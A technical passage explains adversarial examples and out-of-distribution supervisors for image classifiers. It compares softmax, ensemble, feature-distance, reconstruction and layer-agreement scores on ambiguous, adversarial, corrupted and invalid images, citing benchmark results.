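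The fresh network's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 59% on tissue samples, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. It should have done no better than guessing if the alterations were meaningless noise, so they must have contained patterns that help to predict the class of ordinary images. Mouton and colleagues call these patterns "nonrobust features" because a tiny change can switch them from one class to another.

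This supports Dario and colleagues to some extent, since the attack uses patterns from the training distribution. The combination is still unusual because the visible shape belongs to one class and the faint patterns to another. Anyone claiming that an adversarial input is or is not out of distribution therefore needs to name the measure, and also the attack if the measure is based on density or features.

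### Average-case and worst-case failure

Corruption benchmarks measure a classifier's average performance, while attacks look for the worst case. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) expresses both in terms of the *error set* E, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. Robustness to noise is the probability that a random noisy copy of a clean image falls outside E. Robustness to attacks is the proportion of clean images that are more than ε from the nearest point of E. Noise robustness depends on how much of the space around an image is in E, and attack robustness depends on how close E is to the image, so knowing one can help predict the other.

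### Errors in noise imply errors close by

Gaussian noise of size s adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Suppose that the decision boundary near x is flat, that it lies at distance d, and that everything beyond it is an error. The noise causes an error only if it carries the image across the boundary, so only its component perpendicular to the boundary matters. This component is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation s, however many pixels the image has. The error rate m is the probability that it exceeds d:

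m = Φ(−d/s), and therefore d = −s · Φ⁻¹(m),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

If s = 0.1 and m = 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The number of pixel values n does not appear in the formula. It does affect the total length of the noise, which is typically s√n:

| Pixel values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error |
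|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 38.8 | 0.23 |

In this example, the nearest misclassified image is about 167 times closer to the original ImageNet photograph than a typical noisy copy is. It is 0.23 away, a change that would alter each pixel value by about 0.0006 if spread evenly, or 0.15 of a step on the 0–255 scale. The classifier still gets 99% of the noisy copies right, because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the decision boundary.

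The distance d increases only slowly as the classifier becomes more reliable in noise. If the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, d rises from 0.23 to 0.48.

Real decision boundaries are not flat, but the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error sets of any shape. If a proportion m of noisy images are errors, and m is below one half, then the median distance *from a noisy image* to the nearest error is at most −s · Φ⁻¹(m). A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, so no other shape gives a larger median distance at the same error rate. The inequality requires Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction and measures distance with the L2 norm. Ford and colleagues also assume that the noise does not change the true label.

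The theorem does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 classifier could be right about every input within a distance of 5.71 from a clean image and wrong about every input beyond that. With s = 0.1, about 1% of noisy copies would be errors, and a typical noisy copy would be about 0.16 from an error. The clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the flat-boundary formula gives. Whether errors in noise imply adversarial inputs close to clean images therefore depends on the shape of real boundaries, which has to be measured.

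Ford and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with different kinds of training. For each test image, they found the noise size that caused errors in 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the error nearest to the clean image. Most images were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. PGD may miss the nearest error, so the true distances could be shorter than the measured ones.

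One ImageNet example was a photograph of a panda. The classifier labeled 0.1% of copies with noise of size 0.08 as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image that the classifier labeled as a kind of lemur at only 0.024. The formula's prediction was about the right size for the class that appeared in the noise, but other errors can be much closer.

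The researchers also measured the distance from noisy images to the nearest error, which is the distance the theorem limits. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the nearest error to each. The median distances were already close to the theorem's limit, so errors could not be much further from noisy images unless these networks made fewer errors in noise.

In two-dimensional slices through the space of images, errors from noise and from PGD often lay in the same connected region. The only notable difference in these slices was that the PGD error was closer to the clean image. This weakens the idea that adversarial inputs are a separate phenomenon from ordinary failures in noise. On this account, an attack finds the nearest edge of an error region that noise reaches only occasionally.

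### The same distance in a different direction

Kozyra and Reinert ran an experiment that separates the size of a shift from its direction. They trained a small network to compute x₂ − x₁ from pairs of numbers (x₁, x₂). The pairs were drawn from a normal distribution centred on (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. They then moved the centre of the test data 10 units away, in a different direction each time.

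Moving the data in the direction (1, 1) adds 7.07 to both x₁ and x₂, so the correct answer does not change and the shift is harmless. Moving the data in the direction (1, −1) adds 7.07 to x₁ and subtracts 7.07 from x₂, so the correct answer falls by 14.1, to values the network hardly ever saw in training. The network's errors were largest in this direction.

A density score cannot distinguish these cases because density under the training distribution depends only on distance from the centre. The average squared distance is 2 for the training data and 102 for the shifted data, in whichever direction they are shifted. Every shifted set therefore scores as extremely unusual, including the harmless one.

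Kozyra and Reinert's own score multiplies the shift by the network's sensitivity to it:

S = −E[∇f · ∇ln(q/p)],

where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output, p and q are the training and test densities, and E is the average over the test data. If the data move by (v₁, v₂) and the network computes x₂ − x₁ exactly, S equals v₁ − v₂. This is 0 for the harmless shift and 14.1 for the harmful one.

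The experiment shows only that distance from the training data does not determine harm. It does not model an adversarial attack, because the network predicts a number rather than a class, the shift is very large, and the correct answer changes with the data, whereas an attack is supposed to leave the true label unchanged.

The same researchers found a similar pattern with classification. They placed MNIST digits on a larger black background and shifted or rotated them. Shifting the digits left the classifier's accuracy unchanged, while rotating them lowered it, and density-based scores did not distinguish the two. The effect of shifting depends on the network, since Mu and Gilmer's simple network did badly on shifted digits.

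### Does robustness carry over from one kind of shift to another?

If attacks and noise reach the same error regions, training against one should help with the other. Ford and colleagues compared three ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severity levels. The noise in the last column had a size of up to 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with Gaussian noise |
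|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Both special kinds of training helped greatly with noise and glass blur but did considerable harm with fog and changed contrast. The average gain of about five points combines these opposite effects, so it is a poor guide to how well a network will handle images from a car's camera in fog.

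Attacks and noise are linked closely enough that testing with random noise can expose some false defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because of gradient masking. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, so this quick test would have raised suspicion without any attack.

An adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception in the other direction. It resisted small attacks but was only 78.2% accurate under strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. This is probably because such a network treats pixels as either black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat.

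Robustness may not even carry over to a slightly different version of the same corruption. An ImageNet classifier trained with Gaussian noise was 57% accurate on that noise at the highest severity in the ImageNet-C benchmark. Its accuracy was 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, which contain the same corruption after JPEG compression, a difference people can hardly see.

More recent results from medical imaging show larger gains on corrupted images, but lower accuracy on unaltered ones. Mouton and colleagues trained networks adversarially with a budget of 4/255 and tested them on images with added noise, blur, changed contrast and other corruptions. Balanced accuracy on corrupted tissue samples rose from 25% to 46%, and on corrupted retinal scans from 28% to 61%. On unaltered images, it fell from 89% to 76% for tissue samples and from 83% to 73% for retinal scans. Adversarial training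 gave the best results on corrupted images for every dataset except the chest X-rays.

They attribute the gains to less reliance on nonrobust features, since networks trained only on those features also lost most of their accuracy under corruption. They did not compare adversarial training with training on the corruptions themselves, which might have narrowed the gap.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) examined larger, visible changes. They trained ImageNet classifiers on photographs partly covered by coloured geometric patterns. This made the classifiers robust to patterns with new shapes but not new colours. They also compared 36 image models on six types of change, including corruptions and artistic styles. Models with ten times as many parameters had an average error rate about 13 percentage points lower on images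 they had classified correctly before the change. Ten times as much training data corresponded to a reduction of about 3 points.

Mouton and colleagues tested adversarial training only on artificial corruptions, not on naturally shifted data such as scans from another hospital. They suggest independently collected images as a further test. The same training can improve results on blurred images and worsen them on foggy ones, so a good result on one set of corruptions is weak evidence that it will help with new photographs or scans.

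## What does each kind of supervisor measure?

Whether an adversarial input counts as unusual depends on what the supervisor measures. Some supervisors use only the classifier's output. Others compare several predictions for the same input, compare the network's internal activity with its activity on the training data, or examine the image without using the classifier.

### Scores from a single output

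The simplest supervisors need only the class probabilities p₁ to p_K. In the table, p₍₁₎ is the highest of them and p₍₂₎ the second highest. The last two columns give each score for the classifier outputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.05). A larger score means a more suspicious input.

| Score | Formula | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.95, 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, reversed | 1 − p₍₁₎ | 0.5 | 0.05 |
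| Gap between the top two classes, reversed | 1 − (p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎) | 1 | 0.1 |
| DeepGini | 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²) | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| Entropy, in nats | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K) | 0.69 | 0.20 |

DeepGini is the probability that two classes drawn at random from the network's output distribution differ. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *DeepGini* to choose which test images people should label first. They consider it almost equivalent to entropy, but it requires less computation because it needs no logarithms.

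With two classes, the four scores always rank inputs in the same order and therefore have the same AUROC. With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence. The first is more suspicious by the gap score (1 against 0.75), but the second is more suspicious by DeepGini (0.625 against 0.5) and entropy (1.04 against 0.69).

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so these scores lose the logits' overall level. The *energy* score keeps it:

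E = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10, but the energy is −2.41 in the first case and −12.41 in the second. Higher energy is more suspicious because it means no class has strong support. A digit classifier that receives a picture of a shoe may give every digit a low logit, even if one logit is far enough above the others to produce high confidence. Energy is less suited to detecting ambiguous inputs, because logits of 10 and 10 have an energy of −10.69, slightly lower than the −10.00 for logits of 10 and 0.

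All these scores take almost no extra computation once the classifier has run. In Feng and colleagues' tests, DeepGini ranked 10,000 MNIST test images in 0.45 seconds, while a method that used distances inside the network took almost 20 minutes.

The softmax scores are high near the decision boundary, so they should flag attacks that stop just past it. They should also flag ambiguous inputs, provided the boundary runs through the true overlap between classes. As Weiss and colleagues point out, the scores are useless against attacks that continue until the network is confident in a wrong answer.

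Confidence and entropy are hard to predict on unfamiliar inputs, because training shapes a network's output only where there are training data. Suppose a two-class classifier with one input x was trained on values between −1 and 1, and the difference between its logits is 4x. Its confidence is 98% at x = 1 and above 99.9999% at x = 5, although it had no training data there. A more complex network may behave differently after each training run. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on the same simple data in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. All five had high entropy where the classes overlapped, but on unfamiliar inputs the entropy could be high for one network and low for another.

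### Disagreement between repeated predictions

Networks trained on the same data may disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and a supervisor can treat that disagreement as a warning. An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets several predictions from one network. Dropout sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, and developers normally switch it off afterward. With Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same input many times, so each run uses a slightly different network.

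Let p̄ be the average of the predictions p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᵀ⁾, and let H be the entropy. The two main scores are

predictive entropy = H(p̄),

mutual information = H(p̄) − [H(p⁽¹⁾) + … + H(p⁽ᵀ⁾)] / T.

Three pairs of predictions show the difference:

| The two predictions | Average | Predictive entropy | Average of the two entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
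| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Predictive entropy is the same for the first two pairs. Mutual information separates them because it measures how much knowing the true label would tell us about which network is right. The label would strongly favour one network in the first pair but neither in the second, where the two networks gave identical class probabilities. An ambiguous image therefore has high predictive entropy but almost no mutual information when every network divides probability among the classes in much the same way.

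In the third pair, both networks are confident and agree, so both scores are low even if the answer is wrong. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, note that mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy. An attack that moves the average prediction to (0.99, 0.01) therefore limits mutual information to 0.056, no matter how much the individual predictions vary.

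Another score, the *variation ratio*, is the proportion of runs that do not vote for the most common class. It is 0.5 for the first pair, but also for (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), whose mutual information is only 0.0002. The variation ratio therefore does not distinguish real disagreement from near ties.

These scores take much more computing resources than those that use a single output. Using an ensemble means training, storing and running every network in it, and the ensembles that Weiss and colleagues tested had 20. Monte Carlo dropout requires hardly any extra training if the network already has dropout layers, but Weiss and Tonella rate the computation it needs at prediction time as high, because every run is a full prediction.

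Dropout may also produce too little disagreement, since all the runs share one set of weights. Smith and Gal mapped its mutual information on MNIST and found that some images far from the training data got low uncertainty. They suggest combining several networks that each use dropout. Sharing weights should also make attacks harder to detect. If an attack targets one member of an ensemble, the others may still give the right answer and reveal the problem, but with dropout every run uses a version of the attacked network.

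### Distance inside the network

The supervisors in the next group use the network's *features*, the activity of a hidden layer written as a list of numbers. They measure how far a new input's features are from those of the training data.

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced two such scores, called *surprise adequacy*. For classifiers, both compare the new input with training inputs that the classifier puts in the same class. If an attack makes a classifier label a 4 as a 9, the image's features may be ordinary for digits in general but unusual for a 9.

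*Likelihood-based surprise adequacy* (LSA) estimates how densely the training features of the predicted class fill the area around the new input:

LSA = −ln(average of K(a − aᵢ)),

where a is the new input's list of features, aᵢ is that of training input i, and K is a bell-shaped function that is highest at zero. If the density falls by a factor of 100, LSA rises by 4.6.

*Distance-based surprise adequacy* (DSA) is a ratio:

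DSA = dist_a / dist_b.

Here dist_a is the distance from the new input to the nearest training input of the predicted class, and dist_b is the distance from *that training input* to the nearest training input of another class. Suppose the classifier classifies an image as a 9. If the nearest training 9 is 2 units away, and that 9 is 5 units from the nearest training digit of another class, DSA is 2/5 = 0.4. If the new image were 6 units from the same training 9, DSA would be 6/5 = 1.2.

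Kim, Feldt and Yoo intended DSA to be high near the boundary between classes, where dist_b is small. But if the training data include ambiguous images, dist_a is small there too. A new ambiguous image might be 0.5 units from a training image of its predicted class, which is 1 unit from the nearest image of another class. DSA would then be 0.5, hardly more than for the clear 9, so the ratio may not respond to ambiguity at all.

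Both scores are slow to compute when the training set is large, because LSA compares a new input with every stored training input of its class and DSA has to search for nearest neighbours. *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* (Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, 2021) reduced the evaluation time by up to 97% with a more efficient program that gives the same results. The later comparison of 16 supervisors used only 30% of the training data for DSA.

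The third version, *Mahalanobis-distance-based surprise adequacy* (MDSA), comes from work with the carmaker Hyundai on dividing road images into objects. There, every pixel of a training image has its own list of features, so comparing a new pixel with all of them was impractical. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, instead summarise each class by its average features μ and a covariance matrix S, which describes how the features vary together:

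MDSA = √((a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ)).

MDSA measures distance in units of the class's usual spread. Suppose the features of a class have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 1 in another. An input 3 units from the average has an MDSA of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 3 if it lies in the second. The developer calculates μ and S⁻¹ once, and each new input takes only a few matrix operations, however large the training set is.

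MDSA's summary can be too coarse because it treats each class as one oval cloud. If some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without, the training 7s may form two separate clusters. LSA would flag an input halfway between them because no training image is near it, but MDSA would give it a score of 0 because it is at the class average.

A simpler option is to measure the distance from an input to its k-th nearest training input, where the developer chooses k. Setting k above 1 prevents a single odd training image from making nearby inputs look familiar. This *nearest-neighbour* score requires no assumption about the shape of a class and often ignores the predicted class. Computing it again involves searching through stored features.

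### Feature collapse

Distances between features are useful only if the network keeps the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. A classifier is trained to separate its classes, so it may discard information that does not help it do so. *Feature collapse* occurs when the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one.

For example, a network might classify pairs of numbers, (x₁, x₂), whose class depends only on x₁. In the training data, x₂ is always close to 0. The network learns to pass on x₁ and discard x₂, which gives perfect accuracy. The input (1, 50) is far from all the training data but has the same feature as (1, 0). LSA, DSA, MDSA and nearest neighbours therefore give both inputs the same score. So do softmax scores and energy, because the network computes its output from the features. An ensemble also gives both inputs the same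 score if all its members discard x₂.

Training can encourage feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs similar features. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a classifier may discard much of its input because relying on accidental regularities can improve its accuracy on the training distribution. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) studies networks that pass their features to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose confidence depends on similarity to the training data. The standard training objective for this combination directly encourages collapse, so the Gaussian process can be confident about inputs that differ from the training data but have similar features.

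One remedy is to require that distances between inputs survive in the features:

K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′),

where f(x) is the list of features, d is a distance, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower limit prevents different inputs from landing on the same point. The upper limit stops tiny changes to the input from having huge effects. In the example above, (1, 0) and (1, 50) are 50 apart but their features are 0 apart, so no positive K_L is possible.

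Mukhoti and colleagues encourage both limits with two techniques. Residual connections add a block's input x to its output g(x). Spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch distances. If g multiplies any distance by at most 0.9, then x + g(x) preserves at least a tenth of that distance. This guarantee becomes very weak after many blocks because the factors multiply.

After training, the method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and uses the density to measure how unfamiliar an input is. In a network with both techniques, digits and pictures of clothing had clearly separate densities, but in two older types of network without them, the densities overlapped. Even in the better network, density did not separate clear digits from ambiguous ones in the training distribution, so the method uses density for unfamiliar inputs and softmax entropy for ambiguous ones.

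*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that residual connections provide most of the protection against collapse. Also training the network to reconstruct its input did not prevent collapse. Keeping all the information in the input also made the network worse at recognising digits in new colours, because it had to preserve colour, which does not matter for the task.

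### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* used as a supervisor avoids the classifier's features altogether. It learns to rebuild ordinary training images, and the supervisor's score is the average squared difference between the original pixels x and the rebuilt pixels x̂:

error = [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²] / n.

If an autoencoder reconstructs an image with pixel values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, the error is (0.01 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.017. The autoencoder is an additional network that developers have to train and run. They can keep it when they replace the classifier, as long as the training data stay the same.

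The autoencoder's reconstruction error does not depend on the classifier, so an image gets the same score whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong. The error should be high for patterns that the autoencoder has not learned to rebuild, and low for ambiguous images if similar ones were in its training data. The error also depends on the image's complexity. An autoencoder trained on detailed images may rebuild simple unfamiliar ones very well, which would explain why the clothing autoencoder missed digits.

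How well this score detects an attack should depend on the perturbation budget. If the attack changes every pixel by ε and the autoencoder reconstructs the original image perfectly, the error is ε². With ε = 0.25, a budget used on MNIST, the error is 0.0625. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, it is only 0.001, which can easily be too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences in error between photographs.

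### Agreement between layers

*Dissector* checks whether the layers of the network support its final answer. In *DISSECTOR*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) assume that a network should grow more confident from layer to layer about an input it can handle, while other inputs lead to confused guesses in the layers before the final answer. The developer trains a small extra classifier on the activity of each layer, and Dissector takes a weighted average of how strongly these classifiers support the final answer.

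In a simplified version, the support is the probability that an extra classifier assigns to the final class, and three layers have weights of 1, 2 and 3. For an ordinary 9, the support might grow from 0.4 to 0.7 to 0.95, giving a weighted average of (0.4 + 1.4 + 2.85)/6 = 0.78. For a 4 that an attack makes the network classify as a 9, the support might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95, giving a weighted average of 0.56. Softmax confidence would be the same for both images if it depended only on the last layer's 0.95.

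This kind of supervisor should work when an attack has most of its effect in the late layers, but not when the early layers already favour the wrong class. It should also respond to ambiguity, since no layer fully supports either class when an image falls between two.

Wang and colleagues report that Dissector adds only 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per input, but its extra classifiers have to be built beforehand. *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) cites a later evaluation that found this work manual and very time-consuming.

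A related tool, SelfChecker, needs no extra classifiers. For each layer, it estimates the density of each class's training features and picks the class with the highest density at the new input. It raises an alarm if, for most of a chosen set of layers, that class differs from the network's final prediction. Pinconschi and colleagues found that it used the most resources of the three tools they compared.

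### How the classifier's training changes the scores

All the scores except reconstruction error depend on the classifier, so training it differently can change them even if the supervisor's formula stays the same. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested this with 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet by different methods. They applied 21 detectors to each version, using eight sets of images from outside the ImageNet classes.

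Unfamiliar inputs became easier to detect as classifier accuracy rose, but only up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original training method. The networks below that level were mostly adversarially trained ones, which have smaller gaps between logits. Above 76%, detection became slightly worse on average as accuracy rose, and much worse for some detectors. This decline contradicts the common assumption that a more accurate classifier also makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect.

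The training methods may explain the decline. MixUp blends pairs of training images together with their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. Both improve accuracy, but they also compress the features and make the highest logits more alike across inputs, so ordinary and unfamiliar images overlap more. This hurt scores based on the output or on particular patterns of activity more than scores based on distances or other statistics of the features.

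A ranking of supervisors on one classifier may not hold for another, even one with the same structure and training images. ReAct, for example, caps unusually high activations before computing the energy score. It does well with the original training method, but other methods change these activations. Across all the results, the combination of training method and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

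*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) tries to predict which detectors suit a given classifier by measuring *neural collapse*, a pattern in which the features of each class's training images converge towards a single point and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Detectors that use class averages or decision boundaries tended to do better when this pattern was stronger, while those that use gradients or the overall shape of the feature data tended to do better when it was weaker.

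Neural collapse differs from feature collapse, which concerns where unfamiliar inputs end up. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects the two, since a network that gives all images of a class nearly the same features has discarded most of what distinguishes those images. Tight clusters can still help a distance score, because even a small deviation from them stands out, but they are harmful if unfamiliar inputs also land inside them.

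Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained their predictor on one type of network and used it to choose a shortlist of detectors for another, without using any unfamiliar test images. Compared with always using the single strongest detector, the shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. This comparison favours the shortlist because it counts only the best detector on the list, which a developer would still have to identify.

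### What the mechanisms predict

The table gives predictions based only on the mechanisms. These assume that the attack targets a single classifier without accounting for the supervisor, and that the training data include some ambiguous images.

| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Attack that stops at the boundary | Attack that fills a budget | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax scores | Yes | Yes | No | If the classifier becomes unsure | Unreliable |
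| Predictive entropy of an ensemble | Yes | If other members disagree | If other members disagree | If members disagree or are unsure | If members disagree or are unsure |
| Mutual information of an ensemble | No | If other members disagree | If other members disagree | If members disagree | If members disagree |
| Feature distance | No | Probably | Probably | Yes, without feature collapse | Yes, without feature collapse |
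| Reconstruction error | No | Rarely | With a large budget | Depends on the corruption | Yes, unless the image is simple |
| Dissector | Yes | Yes | If early layers resist | If layers disagree | If layers disagree |

The assumption about training data matters most for ambiguous inputs. If the network has learned only from clear digits, an ambiguous digit is also unfamiliar, and its features may lie in the empty space between two classes. A distance score could then flag it, but only because it is unfamiliar.

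Feature distance is only "probably" effective against attacks because an attacked image can also have features typical of the wrong class. The score should work better if it includes a layer where the image still resembles its original class.

If the classifier still recognises a corrupted image, such as a noisy 4, with high confidence, a supervisor that uses softmax scores should accept it, while supervisors that use distance or reconstruction error may flag it. Reconstruction error should also depend on the type of corruption. Noise consists of fine detail that an autoencoder cannot compress, so the error should rise. Blur removes fine detail, so an autoencoder may rebuild a blurred digit more accurately than a sharp one, and the supervisor would then rate the blurred digit as less suspicious than the original.

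## Which supervisors catch which kind of input?

The comparison by Weiss and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of these predictions because it covers ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted and invalid images in a single experiment. They applied 16 supervisors to classifiers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The four types of classifier were a simple convolutional network, a fully connected network, and two deeper networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet. The researchers trained each type five times from different random starting weights and averaged the AUROCs.

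### Ambiguous and unfamiliar images need different scores

The ambiguous images came from AmbiGuess, and the corrupted ones came from MNIST-C and a similar collection for Fashion-MNIST. The invalid images came from giving each model images from the other dataset. The adversarial images came from FGSM, BIM and PGD, which perturb an image up to a set limit, and from DeepFool, which stops just past the decision boundary.

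The table gives the AUROC of nine supervisors, with MNIST first and Fashion-MNIST second in each cell.

| Supervisor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.61 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.97 / 0.89 | – | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.84 / 0.66 |
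| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84 / 0.57 | – | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.88 / 0.70 |
| Dissector | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.76 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| DSA | 0.48 / 0.31 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.90 |
| LSA | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.86 |
| MDSA | 0.31 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 / 0.53 | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.49 |

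Softmax confidence is very good at detecting ambiguous images and mediocre at everything else. The exact formula hardly matters, since the gap score, DeepGini and entropy are all within 0.01 of softmax confidence in every column. MDSA and DSA score high on adversarial and invalid images but below chance on ambiguous ones.

The experiment's design partly explains the low scores on ambiguous images. The training data included images from AmbiGuess, so the classifier had already been trained on ambiguous images like those in the test set. The results therefore do not show how MDSA would respond to an ambiguous digit if the classifier had been trained only on clear ones.

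Familiarity alone would give an AUROC of about 0.5, so it does not fully explain LSA's 0.17. The score may be lower because AmbiGuess decodes each image from only two numbers. Its images may therefore vary less than real handwriting, and a new one may have close neighbours in the training data.

The adversarial column is blank for ensembles because the attacks targeted a single network outside the ensemble, so a score would mostly have measured how well the attacks transfer. These results leave open whether ensembles detect attacks aimed at one of their members. Monte Carlo dropout was tested on the attacks and did no better than plain softmax confidence. This fits the expectation that copies of one network with shared weights tend to fail on the same inputs.

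The autoencoder detected invalid images well only when they were clothing among digits, while MDSA scored above 0.9 both in that case and for digits among clothing. MDSA also came close to DSA on corrupted images with much less computation, so Weiss and colleagues suggest it as a compromise. They conclude that no single supervisor covers all four kinds of input and that developers need several.

The paper's appendix has a separate table for each of the four types of classifier, but the average AUROCs in every table are identical to the overall averages, and only the standard deviations differ. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since the fully connected network was about 91% accurate on ordinary digits and the other three about 99%. The most likely explanation is a copying error, which would mean that the actual averages for each type of classifier are missing.

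The published tables therefore can't show whether MDSA beats softmax confidence on every type of classifier, or whether some supervisor does well on average but fails on one type. Weiss and colleagues say that their findings were consistent across the four types, but a reader can't check this. The standard deviations average 0.015, and the largest is 0.124, which suggests that retraining the same type of network changes the results little.

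### Attacks on colour photographs defeat most scores

Results on small grey images may not hold for photographs. Kozyra and Reinert compared TASTE, their score that weighs a shift by the classifier's sensitivity to it, with existing detectors on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. Their adversarial category averages results over ten sets of images, made with FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack at several perturbation budgets. The corrupted category is CIFAR-10-C. The "standard OOD" category averages results over five collections that researchers often use as unfamiliar data: one of house numbers, one of textures and three of scenes.

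The Mahalanobis detector measures distances between features much as MDSA does. ViM ("virtual-logit matching") combines the energy score with a measure of how far the input's features lie from the main directions of variation in the training features. SCOPED uses a diffusion model to estimate how the density of images slopes and curves around the input. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10, standard OOD | ImageNet, adversarial | ImageNet, standard OOD |
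|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Energy | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| ViM | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| SCOPED | – | – | – | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| TASTE | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Softmax confidence does much worse on attacks here than in Weiss and colleagues' experiment. On ImageNet, the classifier was usually more confident about the attacked photograph than about the ordinary one. One would expect this from attacks that keep going after the classifier has changed its answer. However, the CIFAR-10 average covers values from 0.06 to 0.63, depending on the attack.

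On ImageNet, ViM has the best result on standard OOD data but one of the weaker results on attacks, while SCOPED is best on attacks and at chance on standard OOD data. ViM's weakness on attacks may come from its energy component, because an attack that raises the logit of a wrong class also makes the energy look normal. A developer who tested ViM only on the five standard collections would miss this weakness.

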